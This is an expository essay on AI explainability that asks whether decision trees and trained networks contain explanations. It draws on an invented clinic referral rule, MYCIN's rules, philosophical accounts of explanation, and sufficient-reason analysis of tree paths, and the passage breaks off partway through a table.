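# Do decision trees and learned models contain explanations, and how do people recover them?

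## Rules, models and explanations

A decision tree sorts a case by a sequence of tests on its features and gives an answer at the end. A neural network passes a case, written as numbers, through layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and sends the result to the next layer. Banks use models like these to sort loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. An explanation is, roughly, an answer to a why-question that lets someone understand something, though philosophers dispute which further conditions it must meet. Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether trees and networks contain explanations of what they do or whether people have to make them. The answer affects what a patient, a loan applicant or a regulator can reasonably expect when asking why a model decided as it did.

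### One rule, two models

Take an invented clinic with a single rule: refer a patient to hospital if the patient has (fever and rash) or (stiff neck and drowsiness). Each of the four signs is either present or absent, which makes sixteen possible kinds of patient, and the rule sends seven of them to hospital. As a decision tree, the rule runs like this:

1. Test for fever. If it is present, go to step 2; if not, go to step 3.
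2. Test for rash. If it is present, refer; if not, go to step 3.
3. Test for stiff neck. If it is present, go to step 4; if not, do not refer.
4. Test for drowsiness. If it is present, refer; if not, do not refer.

The branches of a tree never rejoin, so a full drawing shows steps 3 and 4 twice, once for patients with fever but no rash and once for patients without fever. The full tree has six tests and seven endings. A patient's path is the series of tests and results between the top of the tree and an answer. The path for a patient with a stiff neck and drowsiness but no fever has three tests (no fever, stiff neck, drowsy) and ends in referral. If the patient also has a fever but no rash, the path has four tests, even though a stiff neck and drowsiness are enough to determine the answer whatever the other signs are. Computer scientists call a smallest set of feature values that determines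 the answer in this way a sufficient reason.

The clinic's staff could write that tree by hand, or a network could learn the same function from the clinic's records. Räz (2024) describes this procedure, supervised learning, in general terms in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. The data are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its correct output. Here xᵢ records each of the four signs as 1 or 0, and yᵢ is 1 if a doctor referred the patient. The model computes a function F from inputs to outputs, which is inaccurate at first. An optimisation procedure measures the error on the training records and adjusts the model's parameters, the weights and thresholds of its units, to reduce it. Developers then check F on records that they held back from training.

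One network that can carry out this rule has two units in its middle layer. The first adds 1 for fever and 1 for rash and switches on if the total exceeds 1.5. The second does the same for stiff neck and drowsiness. An output unit adds the two results and refers the patient if the total exceeds 0.5. The middle layer is necessary because no single weighted sum of the signs would work. The weights for fever and rash would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for stiff neck and drowsiness, so all four would add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for fever and stiff neck must not exceed the threshold together, and neither must those for rash and drowsiness, so all four could add up to at most twice the threshold.

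Training would rarely produce numbers as tidy as these, and many other settings give the same sixteen answers. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but do not typically decide the final parameter values. If the records include no patient with all four signs, even the data do not determine the answer for such a patient.

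Zednik counts decision trees among the architectures that developers can train in this way. This complicates a familiar contrast, which *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* draws between a decision tree that experts have programmed, where the route to a decision is clear, and machine learning, where even the developers cannot say how the system reached a particular decision. The two cases differ both in who or what set the rule and in how easily a person can follow it. If an algorithm had found the clinic's tree in the records, nobody would have written down a reason for any of its tests, but a nurse could still follow every path.

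### Three why-questions

Suppose the network refers a child whose only signs are fever and rash, and the parents ask why. If they want to know why the model gave this answer, the reason is that the child's record contains both signs and the model refers every patient who has both. They may instead want to know why the model has that rule, which depends on the records and the training procedure or, for a tree written by hand, on the people who wrote it. Or they may be asking why children with fever and rash tend to need a hospital, which only medicine can answer. Perhaps an infection produces both signs and becomes dangerous without treatment, but the clinic's records contain only four signs and a decision, not the infection.

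In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) use a loan example to distinguish explaining a model from explaining the world. Asking why the system denied me credit is different from asking why I am not creditworthy. They report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping these questions apart. One reason is that a model can be accurate by using a good proxy, without following any causes. If the clinic's records also named the nurse on duty, and one nurse saw all the urgent cases, a network could refer patients by nurse and be right nearly every time. The nurse would then explain the model's answer but not why the child needed a hospital.

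Where the rule came from is separate from both questions. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) use a distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to size, since a diagnostic system may have millions of parameters and human short-term memory holds very little. They attribute training opacity to learning algorithms, which can be sensitive to tiny changes in the data and even to the order in which the records arrive. A network can have training opacity without inference opacity. The clinic's network has only a dozen or so numbers, so a patient doctor could work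 out every answer on paper and still not know how the records had produced those numbers.

Räz generalises this by sorting explanations by what they explain and what they explain it with. Both are chosen from the same list: the system in the world, the data, the function, the model that computes it and the optimisation procedure. Using the trained model to explain one of its outputs gives understanding *of* the model, while using it to explain something about disease gives understanding *with* the model. On this scheme, facts about training may be relevant to a patient's question even if the patient has no interest in how training works, because a good explanation of the output may draw on them.

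### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Carl Hempel's account of explanation was dominant for much of the twentieth century, and his papers of the 1940s to 1960s have structured the discussion ever since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. On his deductive-nomological model, as the philosophy blog Understanding Society (2012) summarises it, someone explains an outcome by giving a deductively valid argument whose premises include at least one general law and whose conclusion describes the outcome. We can give a similar argument in the clinic example. The clinic's model refers every patient with fever and rash, and this child has both, so the model refers this child. It is doubtful that a regularity in one clinic's software counts as a law, but the argument is sound.

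Deriving a fact from a rule and other facts does not always explain it. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) repeats a standard example in which the length of an object helps to explain the length of its shadow. Either length can be calculated from the other, but it would be strange to explain the object's length by its shadow. Similarly, in the clinic, anyone who knows the rule can deduce that the child had a fever from the facts that the model referred the child and that the child had no stiff neck, but the referral does not explain the fever.

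Many philosophers turned to causes because causes run in one direction only. On James Woodward's interventionist account, as Buijsman sets it out, an explanation needs a generalisation that connects changes in some feature with changes in the outcome, and it needs the feature's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must yield the actual outcome for the actual value and correctly predict a different outcome for at least one other value that an intervention could bring about. An intervention is a deliberate change that affects the outcome only through that feature. Deleting "rash" from the child's record changes the answer from referral to no referral, so the rash helps explain the answer. For a patient with all four signs, the same deletion changes nothing, so an explanation has to cover the removal of two signs at once, one from each pair. Covering one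 such change satisfies Woodward's minimum, but a good explanation covers many.

The same test distinguishes what changes the model's answer from what changes the child's need for a hospital. If a drug brings down the child's fever, the model's answer changes to "do not refer", but the child still has the infection and still needs a hospital.

Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explaining a fact involves deriving it. On his unificationist account, an explanation lets people derive many different facts from one pattern of argument, as Newton's laws did for falling bodies and planets. The clinic's pattern would be "a patient with A and B goes to hospital", where A and B are either fever and rash or stiff neck and drowsiness. These two pairs of signs cover all seven kinds of referral, so the pattern provides modest unification. If doctors found that both pairs came from the same infection, that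 discovery would unify far more, but it would come from outside the rule.

What counts as a good answer also depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. Buijsman borrows a story from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said that he was full. That explained why he threw the food rather than eating it, but his father wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate. Similarly, parents who ask why the model referred their daughter rather than her brother need to hear about her rash, not the fever both children had. Buijsman reports fairly wide agreement that all explanations answer contrastive questions. Räz disagrees and thinks that when a function is simple enough, someone can answer the plain question about an output without any contrast. The clinic's rule, which fits in one line, looks like such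 a case, but a network with millions of parameters does not.

People also disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is. For Hempel it is an argument, which can exist even if nobody reads it. Some researchers in cognitive science instead treat explaining as a purely cognitive activity and an explanation as a kind of mental representation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*. Martens and colleagues lean toward this second view. They quote the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's view that to understand a phenomenon is to have a working model of it in one's mind, and they call an explanation of an AI system good when it fits the mental model of the person who receives it. By that standard, the clinic's tree could be a good explanation for a nurse and a bad one for the parents.

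AI researchers often use the word "explanation" more loosely than any of these accounts allow. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the vast majority of work on explainable AI produces simplified approximations of complicated functions, and these approximations work more like scientific models than like the explanations that philosophers and psychologists study.

### Marr's levels

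The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels, and Zednik applies them to machine learning. The computational level covers what the system does, described as a function *f* from input states to output states, and why it does it, explained by showing that *f* matches some regularity *f′* in the environment. The algorithmic level covers how the system gets from input to output, through which intermediate states and in what order. The implementational level covers where those states and steps are physically located.

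For the clinic, *f* is the table of sixteen kinds of patient and their answers. The tree and the network both give exactly these answers, so somebody who knows only the table cannot tell which model produced it. They differ at the algorithmic level. The tree runs one test after another and stops as soon as an answer is fixed, while the small network computes both pairs at once and then combines them. The tree itself could be implemented on a poster in the corridor, in a nurse's memory or in a chip.

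Answering Marr's "why" only means finding which regularity, *f′*, a model tracks. Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, of a network that seemed to have learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but was sorting photographs by the weather, because all the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine. Its outputs were correct, but the regularity behind them had nothing to do with tanks. No level of Marr's scheme explains why *f′* holds, which in the clinic's case would mean explaining why fever and rash go with danger.

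Zednik also adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who does not know the elements that matter for explaining it. Those elements vary from person to person. An engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour needs to know its intermediate states, while the parents need to hear about signs and illnesses and could ignore the weights. Zednik considers many such explanations of one system equally legitimate.

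People disagree about whether a model contains an explanation before anyone asks for one. On one view, the tree and the network only carry out the rule, and an explanation exists only once a person uses them, along with other knowledge, to answer a why-question. Defenders of readable models hold that a decision tree of modest size is its own explanation, since anyone can follow the path from a patient's signs to the answer. A bolder claim is that the structure a trained network has learned implicitly contains an explanation of the network's behaviour before anyone has understood it, and that researchers can recover this explanation.

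## The view that people make the explanations and models do not hold them

Doctors explain things to patients from diagnosis through treatment and follow-up. In *Artificial intelligence and explanation* (*European Journal of Radiology*, 2024), Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen of the Netherlands Cancer Institute consider what would happen if algorithms that explain nothing took over some of these steps. They warn that medicine could find it harder to catch mistakes, keep patients' trust and create new knowledge, according to the abstract quoted in *Netherlands Cancer Institute Reports Findings in Artificial Intelligence* (Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News, 2024). They still think people can come to understand even the most opaque models, because physicists have learned a lot about the laws of nature, which are also black boxes with "no upfront explanation".

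### Black boxes and laws of nature

The spectrum of hydrogen fits this description. Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, found a formula for them:

λ = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 in Balmer's formula gives 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, very close to the measured values. Balmer had looked for a pattern in the numbers, much as a training procedure fits a function to records, and his formula did not explain why hydrogen glows at those wavelengths. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies and that it gives off light when it drops to a lower one. The visible lines come from drops to the second-lowest energy, which is why the formula contains a 4, or 2². Astronomers had also attributed some lines in starlight to hydrogen,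 but Bohr explained them as light from helium that had lost an electron, which nobody could have worked out from Balmer's formula alone.

Laid out in steps, the argument in Marcus and Teuwen's abstract is roughly this:

1. Nature presents physicists with laws but not with explanations of them.
2. Physicists have nevertheless come to understand a good deal about those laws, by making explanations themselves.
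3. A black-box model puts doctors and developers in a similar position, because it comes without an explanation.
4. So doctors and developers can come to understand black-box models too, by making explanations themselves.

According to Marcus and Teuwen, developers help make the explanations, and radiologists play a critical part in continuously improving the models.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Unlike physicists, people who study a network can read every number in it, run it again on any input and change any part of it to see what happens. These advantages make the conclusion easier to accept, since a network should be easier to investigate than an atom. But they also leave room for the network to contain an explanation in a form that nobody has yet learned to read, a possibility that is easy to miss in the comparison with physics. "No upfront explanation" means only that nobody receives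 an explanation along with the model. According to the argument, people have work to do, but it leaves open whether they must invent an explanation or find one already in the model.

The comparison is also about black boxes, and a small decision tree is not one. To extend the view to readable models, its defenders need a case where anyone could read the rule but the explanation was still missing.

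### A rule without its reason

One such case arose in the 1970s with MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge) that Stanford researchers built to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about why one of its rules was so hard to understand. The rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." As Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

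Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives a partly medical and partly social reason for not prescribing tetracycline to young children. The drug binds in their growing bones, a process called chelation, and this discolours their teeth. Doctors avoid giving it because blackened permanent teeth are an undesirable change to the body. MYCIN's rule contained only an age and a prohibition, without this explanation. The rule still worked because the intermediate steps generally stay the same from patient to patient.

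MYCIN had an explanation facility. In one consultation, the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced the reply that this would help determine whether the patient had received corticosteroids. A third brought up a rule that treated steroids as evidence that the patient's meningitis came from *E. coli* or one of two other kinds of bacteria. MYCIN answered each WHY by finding a rule that used the fact in question and reporting what that rule was used to conclude. Typing WHY again would never have produced an explanation of how steroids are connected to *E. coli*.

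Other questions had true answers that no teacher would want to give. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was only the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why the program brought up alcoholism before steroids, the answer was that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

When Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he discovered how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do. Wallis and Shortliffe found the same kind of gap in MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. Doctors combine the two because they work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections, but the rule omitted this reason. They attributed such omissions to efficiency, since experts already know the causal mechanisms, though a novice may need them to understand a decision.

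Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by what justifies them, and only some have a gap of this kind. Some rules identify a thing by its properties, as when the shape and staining of an organism suggest its genus. Others state a definition, and others state a fact about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant. He thought that naming the property, definition or fact was enough to justify these rules. Causal rules need much more, because they leave out the disease process that justifies them.

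Clancey found that the doctors who wrote the rules very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. He concluded that most of the rules were patterns of reasoning that had evolved to cope with ordinary cases. This supports the view that people make explanations, because even the doctors who wrote a rule had to work out its justification afterwards. The gap is also not peculiar to machines, since a doctor can follow the tetracycline rule for years without knowing the reason for it.

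The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. Suppose a young child has a potentially fatal infection that tetracycline would treat. A doctor who knows that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth can break it to try to save the child's life. MYCIN had no basis for weighing stained teeth against death. Clancey also describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Doctors associated the disease with travel to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients could catch it without going there because freak winds had carried the organism to them. The rules failed, but the mechanism of the disease had not changed, so someone who understood the mechanism could make sense of the new cases.

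### What Clancey added

Clancey's remedy was to record three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules had left out or mixed together, which he called support, structure and strategy. Support is the justification for a rule. The steroids rule, for example, holds because steroids impair the immune response and so leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. Structure is the set of categories that organise the rules, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. Strategy is the plan for using the rules, such as considering common causes before unusual ones.

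He also describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. Bacterial infections tend to follow one script: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. The program restated the facts in each rule as steps in that script. For a rule that linked alcoholism to meningitis from the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. The tetracycline rule was not among the 40, so Clancey worked out its causal chain on paper.

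A larger project, NEOMYCIN, rebuilt the rule base to make the categories and the strategy explicit. One of its general rules was to pursue unusual causes if there were any, and the program could apply it to any disease whose causes it had sorted into usual and unusual. Rebuilding the rule base took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because nobody could tell from the rules alone what every clause was for.

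The rule for protein in spinal fluid shows how much of the explanation came from those conversations. It resembles a trained model more than most of MYCIN's rules do. It divides protein levels into five bands and, for each band, gives numbers for and against viral, bacterial, fungal and tubercular infection. An expert summarized the pattern by saying that below 40 he thought of viruses, and above 100 he thought of the other three. When pressed, he said that a low value suggested an acute process and a high one a severe or long-term process. Finally, he said that an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. Someone could have found the first statement by graphing the rule, but the last, which makes sense of the others, was not in the table.

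Clancey's additions show that people can put reasons into a program, so the gap in MYCIN was specific to its rules and not a limit of programs in general. The additions still leave some steps unjustified, because the support for a causal rule consists of further steps that each need support of their own. The tetracycline chain, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. A doctor's explanation also leaves steps unjustified, and it still counts as an explanation, because nobody could explain anything if every step had to be justified.

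### Conjectures that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people create explanations by guessing what exists and how it behaves, then looking for faults in the guess by argument and experiment. They do not extract explanations from observations. In his view, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if someone changes its details, it no longer accounts for what it was meant to account for.

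Deutsch's main example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another god with another grievance and explain winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered this way. It implies that the southern hemisphere has summer when the northern hemisphere has winter, and if that were false, the theory would be hard to fix.

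The age in the tetracycline rule is easy to vary. Clancey gives it as 8 in the 1983 article and as 7 in his recollections ten years later, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either number, or to reject 12. The explanation does constrain the age, because if the danger is to permanent teeth while they form, the limit should fall at about the age when most of them have finished forming. A doctor could check that against what dentists know.

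But something can be hard to vary without being an explanation. The clinic's decision tree is hard to vary, since removing any of its tests would give some patients the wrong answer. Deutsch's criterion separates good explanations from bad ones. It applies to claims about what exists and why it behaves as it does, and the tree contains no such claims about infections.

In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but gives no explanations. Engineers who wanted a spaceship would still have to design one before asking the oracle whether it would fly. If the oracle predicted an explosion, they would have to work out the cause themselves. A perfectly accurate diagnostic network would leave doctors in much the same position. They could ask it about any patient, but they would have to decide which patients to ask about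 and think of explanations for the answers.

Deutsch thinks that genes contain knowledge, for instance of how to build a wing that works, which variation and selection produced without any explanation. Trained networks look similar, since training keeps the changes that reduce error without any account of why they do. But Deutsch's "people" are any beings that can create explanations, and he would include an artificial one. A model that made conjectures and criticized them would be making explanations as people do. His account therefore supports the claim that explanations come from conjecture and criticism, but not the claim that they exist only in minds. One can consistently think that the tilt theory began as a guess and that astronomy books now contain it.

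### Explanations and their recipients

Another argument for the view starts from the person who receives the explanation. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach claim that whether something is explainable depends on the recipient. If so, the same model would explain something to one person and nothing to another, and it seems that no model could contain an explanation by itself.

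Clancey's work on MYCIN gives this claim some support. He found no natural place to stop when filling in the steps behind a rule. The tetracycline chain could include the molecules involved in chelation or leave chelation out, and the right choice depends on how deeply the person wants to understand the rule and what they already know. He thought most readers feel satisfied once they hear that the drug discolours teeth, because they already know why people do not want black teeth. He made a similar point about the phrase "compromised host". It labels a causal pattern that doctors understood poorly, but it helps because people can connect it with the familiar picture of infection as a war in which the body's defences are down.

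A recipient's satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation. For a long time, medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it is still a good memory aid and still satisfies people who don't know it is wrong. If satisfaction were the test, it would be as good an explanation as a true one. A more careful version of the view that people make the explanations is that the recipient's knowledge and purposes determine which facts are worth mentioning, but not whether those facts are true or account for the outcome. On that version, a model could contain facts that would explain something to the right person.

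Clancey later gave more weight to the people who receive an explanation. In 1983 he had treated a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, which people use to improve a model by noting where the previous one had failed them. He thought different circumstances could support any number of rationales for or against the same rule. He also regretted having labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He had even come to think that transparency is a relation between a design and the practices of the community that uses it, rather than a property of the system. This resembles Zednik's point that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, but Clancey drew a lesson for teaching from it.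 If he could start again, he would have challenged medical students to find real cases that MYCIN could not handle and to explain why it had failed.

### The textbook objection

A pharmacology textbook might explain that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them. People say the book contains an explanation even though a reader who knows no chemistry, or no English, could not understand it, and they would say the same of a copy that nobody had opened. If needing a suitable reader does not stop a book from containing an explanation, it does not stop a decision tree or a network either, so the argument from recipients fails as it stands.

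One reply is to deny that books contain explanations. On this account, books contain only ink, and "contains an explanation" is short for "lets a suitable reader come up with one". Clancey leans toward this position in his later remarks. The position is consistent, but it makes the view much less interesting. People who ask whether a network contains an explanation want to know whether it resembles a textbook in this respect, and being told that strictly speaking no object contains one doesn't answer their question.

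It is better to accept that the textbook contains the explanation and ask what a competent reader has to add. Someone who knows the language and some basic chemistry can learn from the textbook why young children should not have the drug, because the text describes the connection between the drug and the teeth. The same reader would be as puzzled by MYCIN's rule as Clancey was in 1975. He understood every word, but the rule doesn't mention teeth, so rereading it would not have helped, and he had to get the connection from medicine.

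The book and the rule also differ in how they can be wrong. Suppose researchers found that tetracycline does not harm children's teeth but damages their livers. The textbook page would be false, but the rule would be as good as before, since doctors should still not give the drug to young children. A text that contains an explanation can be refuted in this way. Biologists could discredit the glucose story because it was a claim about how the sign comes about.

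Clancey's program for the meningitis rules printed sentences about how alcoholism lets organisms into the lungs. A competent reader could understand these sentences, and a biologist could refute them. By the standard that MYCIN's rule fails, the program contained at least partial explanations, as a textbook does, even though people had made them and put them there. So the claim that models never hold explanations is false. A more defensible claim is that a model does not come to hold an explanation merely by carrying out a rule correctly, and that anyone who thinks a particular model holds one has to show where it is.

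That is difficult to show for a trained network, because its weights are not written in a language that anyone could be competent in. Someone who believes in implicit explanations could compare the weights to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which had content all along even though nobody could read them for well over a thousand years. But hieroglyphs had that content because scribes shared conventions that fixed what the signs meant, and no such conventions exist for a network's weights. Tree rings seem a closer comparison. Narrow rings are evidence of a drought, but the botanist who reads them supplies the explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a network uses its internal states to compute its answers, whereas a tree does not use its rings to work out anything about the next drought. The case for implicit explanations draws on that use, and on the argument that a network's success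 with new cases would be a miracle if it had picked up nothing real.

Whether the clinic's decision tree contains an explanation depends on the question. Like MYCIN's rule, it does not help a parent who wants to know why children with fever and rash need a hospital. But a parent who wants to know why the model referred this child only has to follow the path through the tree, without any outside knowledge. By the standard that counts against MYCIN's rule, the tree seems to contain an answer to that question.

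## The view that a readable decision tree is its own explanation

Researchers often deal with an unreadable model by fitting a simpler one to imitate it and calling the imitation an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that they should build a readable model instead. Readable models, she writes, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". She suggests governments could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

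### Rudin's case for readable models

An imitation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. If it always agreed, people could use it instead of the black box. Even an imitation with nearly identical outputs may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could match COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS does not use race.

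A decision tree needs no imitation, because the path that a case follows is the calculation itself. Anyone can check each result on the path against the person's record and spot a mistyped entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. As an alternative she offers a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

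1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A judge who reads the list can see that it doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh that separately. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

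In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define an explanation of a tree's prediction for a case as the rule of the path that the case follows. One of their trees predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the temperature of the room, T₁, and the extra warmth from a heater, T₂. If the room is at −10 °C and the heater adds 20 degrees, the prediction is "liquid" and the explanation is the rule "if 0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100, then liquid". They consider trees transparent unless the trees are large.

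Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, add that any number of explanations can fit a decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation introspective if it comes from that process, as a tree's path does. They also admit that every program on an ordinary computer has a kind of introspective explanation, since someone could print the contents of the memory after each instruction. A printout of a network's weights and activations also records the computation exactly, but it is useless to nearly everyone. So exactness isn't enough to make a path an explanation, because the path also has to let a reader see what the answer depended on.

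### Four tests where two would do

Suppose the clinic's tree refers a girl after finding that she has a fever, no rash, a stiff neck and drowsiness. If the clinic gives her parents all four findings as the reason for the referral, it includes two that made no difference. The tree would still have referred her without the fever or with a rash.

The idea of a sufficient reason makes this precise. Let f be the function that a model computes, v a case and c the model's answer, so that f(v) = c. A set E of feature values from v is a sufficient reason for the answer if it meets two conditions:

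- f(x) = c for every possible case x that has the values in E;
- no set that leaves out some of the values in E also has this property.

Stiff neck and drowsiness meet both conditions. Four of the sixteen kinds of patient have both signs, and the model refers all four, but it does not refer every patient with a stiff neck or every drowsy patient. The girl's whole path meets only the first condition. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use a rule of the same form, with the same combination of values, in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. They gave a tree-learning program all sixteen possible cases, and it produced the clinic's tree. Removing any test from that tree would make some of its answers wrong, so the problem does not come from a badly built tree.

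A sufficient reason is smallest only in the sense that it contains no superfluous values, and one case can have several. A patient with all four signs has two: fever with rash, and stiff neck with drowsiness. Sufficient reasons for the same case can also differ in size. If the clinic required vomiting as well as a stiff neck and drowsiness, a patient with all five signs would have one sufficient reason with two values and another with three. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees with such differences for a proof about a language for querying classifiers.

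Hempel's model of explanation has the same problem. Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1971 that the law "no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant" validly implies that a particular man who takes them will not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. The girl's path is also a valid argument that includes an irrelevant condition, "no rash". Including it can mislead, because in this rule a rash can only count in favour of referral. Parents who read "no rash" among the reasons could conclude that a rash would have kept their daughter out of hospital.

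### Two trees for one function

The clinic could have used a tree with the tests in a different order:

1. Test for stiff neck. If it is present, go to step 2; if not, go to step 3.
2. Test for drowsiness. If it is present, refer; if not, go to step 3.
3. Test for fever. If it is present, go to step 4; if not, do not refer.
4. Test for rash. If it is present, refer; if not, do not refer.

This tree gives the same sixteen answers, but the girl's path now has only two results, stiff neck and drowsy, which are her sufficient reason. McTavish, Boner, Rudin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call trees that give the same answers predictively equivalent. They observe that practitioners usually deploy only one of them, although any order of tests is equally justified.

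The choice of tree can change the explanation. For a patient with all four signs, the path in the original tree is fever and rash, while the path in the reordered tree is stiff neck and drowsiness. Two clinics, one using each tree, would agree about every patient but give this patient's parents reasons with nothing in common. The order also matters when information is missing. If the thermometer is broken, a nurse using the original tree cannot get past step 1, even when a stiff neck and drowsiness are enough to determine the answer.

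McTavish and colleagues counted equivalent trees among all the small trees whose performance came close to the best on a dataset. For data on whether people would accept a coupon, they found about 666 such trees but only about 55 different functions. Leaving out trivial duplicates reduced the trees to about 136, which is still more than two for each function. For data on re-arrest, they found about 12,800 trees, about 3,900 after leaving out trivial duplicates, and about 2,100 different functions.

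Reordering the clinic's tests helps the girl but lengthens the path for some other patients. A patient with a fever, a rash and a stiff neck but no drowsiness has a path of two tests in the original tree and four in the new one. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is a sufficient reason. No tree for the clinic's rule can meet that condition, so no order of tests removes the redundancy for every patient. Whichever sign a tree tests first, the result appears on every path. If the first test is for fever, consider a patient without a fever but with a stiff neck and drowsiness. That patient has only one sufficient reason, which does not mention fever, so "no fever" is redundant on the patient's path. The same argument applies to each of the other signs. In the clinic's original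 tree, five of the seven paths contain something redundant, and half of the sixteen kinds of patient follow one of those five.

### How large the excess can get

In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues extend the clinic's rule to any even number of features, n, arranged in pairs. The model answers yes if a patient has both features of at least one pair. Suppose a tree tests the pairs in order, and a patient has both features of the last pair but only the first feature of every other pair. The tree must test both features of each earlier pair before it reaches the last, so the path contains n results. The sufficient reason contains only the two results from the last pair, so the excess is n − 2, which grows without limit as n grows.

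With ten pairs of signs, the patient's path has twenty test results, eighteen of them redundant. The whole tree needs 2,046 tests, because each new pair requires two copies of the tree for the pairs after it. The rule could still fit on an index card, so the excess comes from trees being a clumsy way to write a list of alternatives.

The 2022 paper has a simpler example in which no order of tests avoids redundancy. Suppose a clinic refers anyone who has at least one of m danger signs. Whichever sign a tree tests first, the clinic refers the patient if it is present. If it is absent, the tree has to apply the same rule to the other m − 1 signs. Repeating this step leads to a path on which m − 1 signs are absent and the last one is present. That last sign is enough to justify the referral, so the path contains m test results while a sufficient reason contains one. Every correct tree for this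 rule has such a path, though which patients follow it depends on the tree.

### Working out a sufficient reason from a tree

A person or a program can find the girl's sufficient reason by looking at the paths she did not follow. The original tree has four paths that end without a referral, and each conflicts with at least one of her values.

| Path that ends without a referral | The girl's values that rule it out |
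|---|---|
| no fever, no stiff neck | fever, stiff neck |
| no fever, stiff neck, not drowsy | fever, drowsy |
| fever, no rash, no stiff neck | stiff neck |
| fever, no rash, stiff neck, not drowsy | drowsy |

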